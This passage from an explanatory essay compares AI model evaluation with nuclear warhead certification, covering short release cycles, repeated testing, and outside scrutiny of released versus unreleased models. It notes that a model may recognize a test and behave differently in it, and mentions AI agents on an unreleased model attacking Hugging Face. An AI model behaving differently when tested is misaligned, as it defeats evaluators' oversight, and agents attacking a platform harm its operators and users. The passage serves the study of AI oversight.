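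Competition among AI developers also leaves outside evaluators little time. The annual warhead assessment takes about 14 months and covers the same few designs each year, so reviewers can catch problems they missed the year before. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5. A 20-working-day evaluation of Opus 5 would have taken nearly half that time, and many of its conclusions would have needed rechecking for the new model.

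AI evaluators have one large advantage over those who certify warheads, because they can repeatedly run the system they are judging. An evaluator can give a model the same dangerous task a thousand times, while nobody can explode a thousand W76 warheads to count the failures. The old nuclear tests were few, but a warhead could not recognize a test and behave differently in it, as a model may. Even a thousand good results may therefore not predict what a model will do for an actual user.

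Once an AI model is on sale, customers and independent researchers can contradict the developer's claims about it, which is a further check that warheads never get. They cannot do this for models the company has not released. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased OpenAI model.
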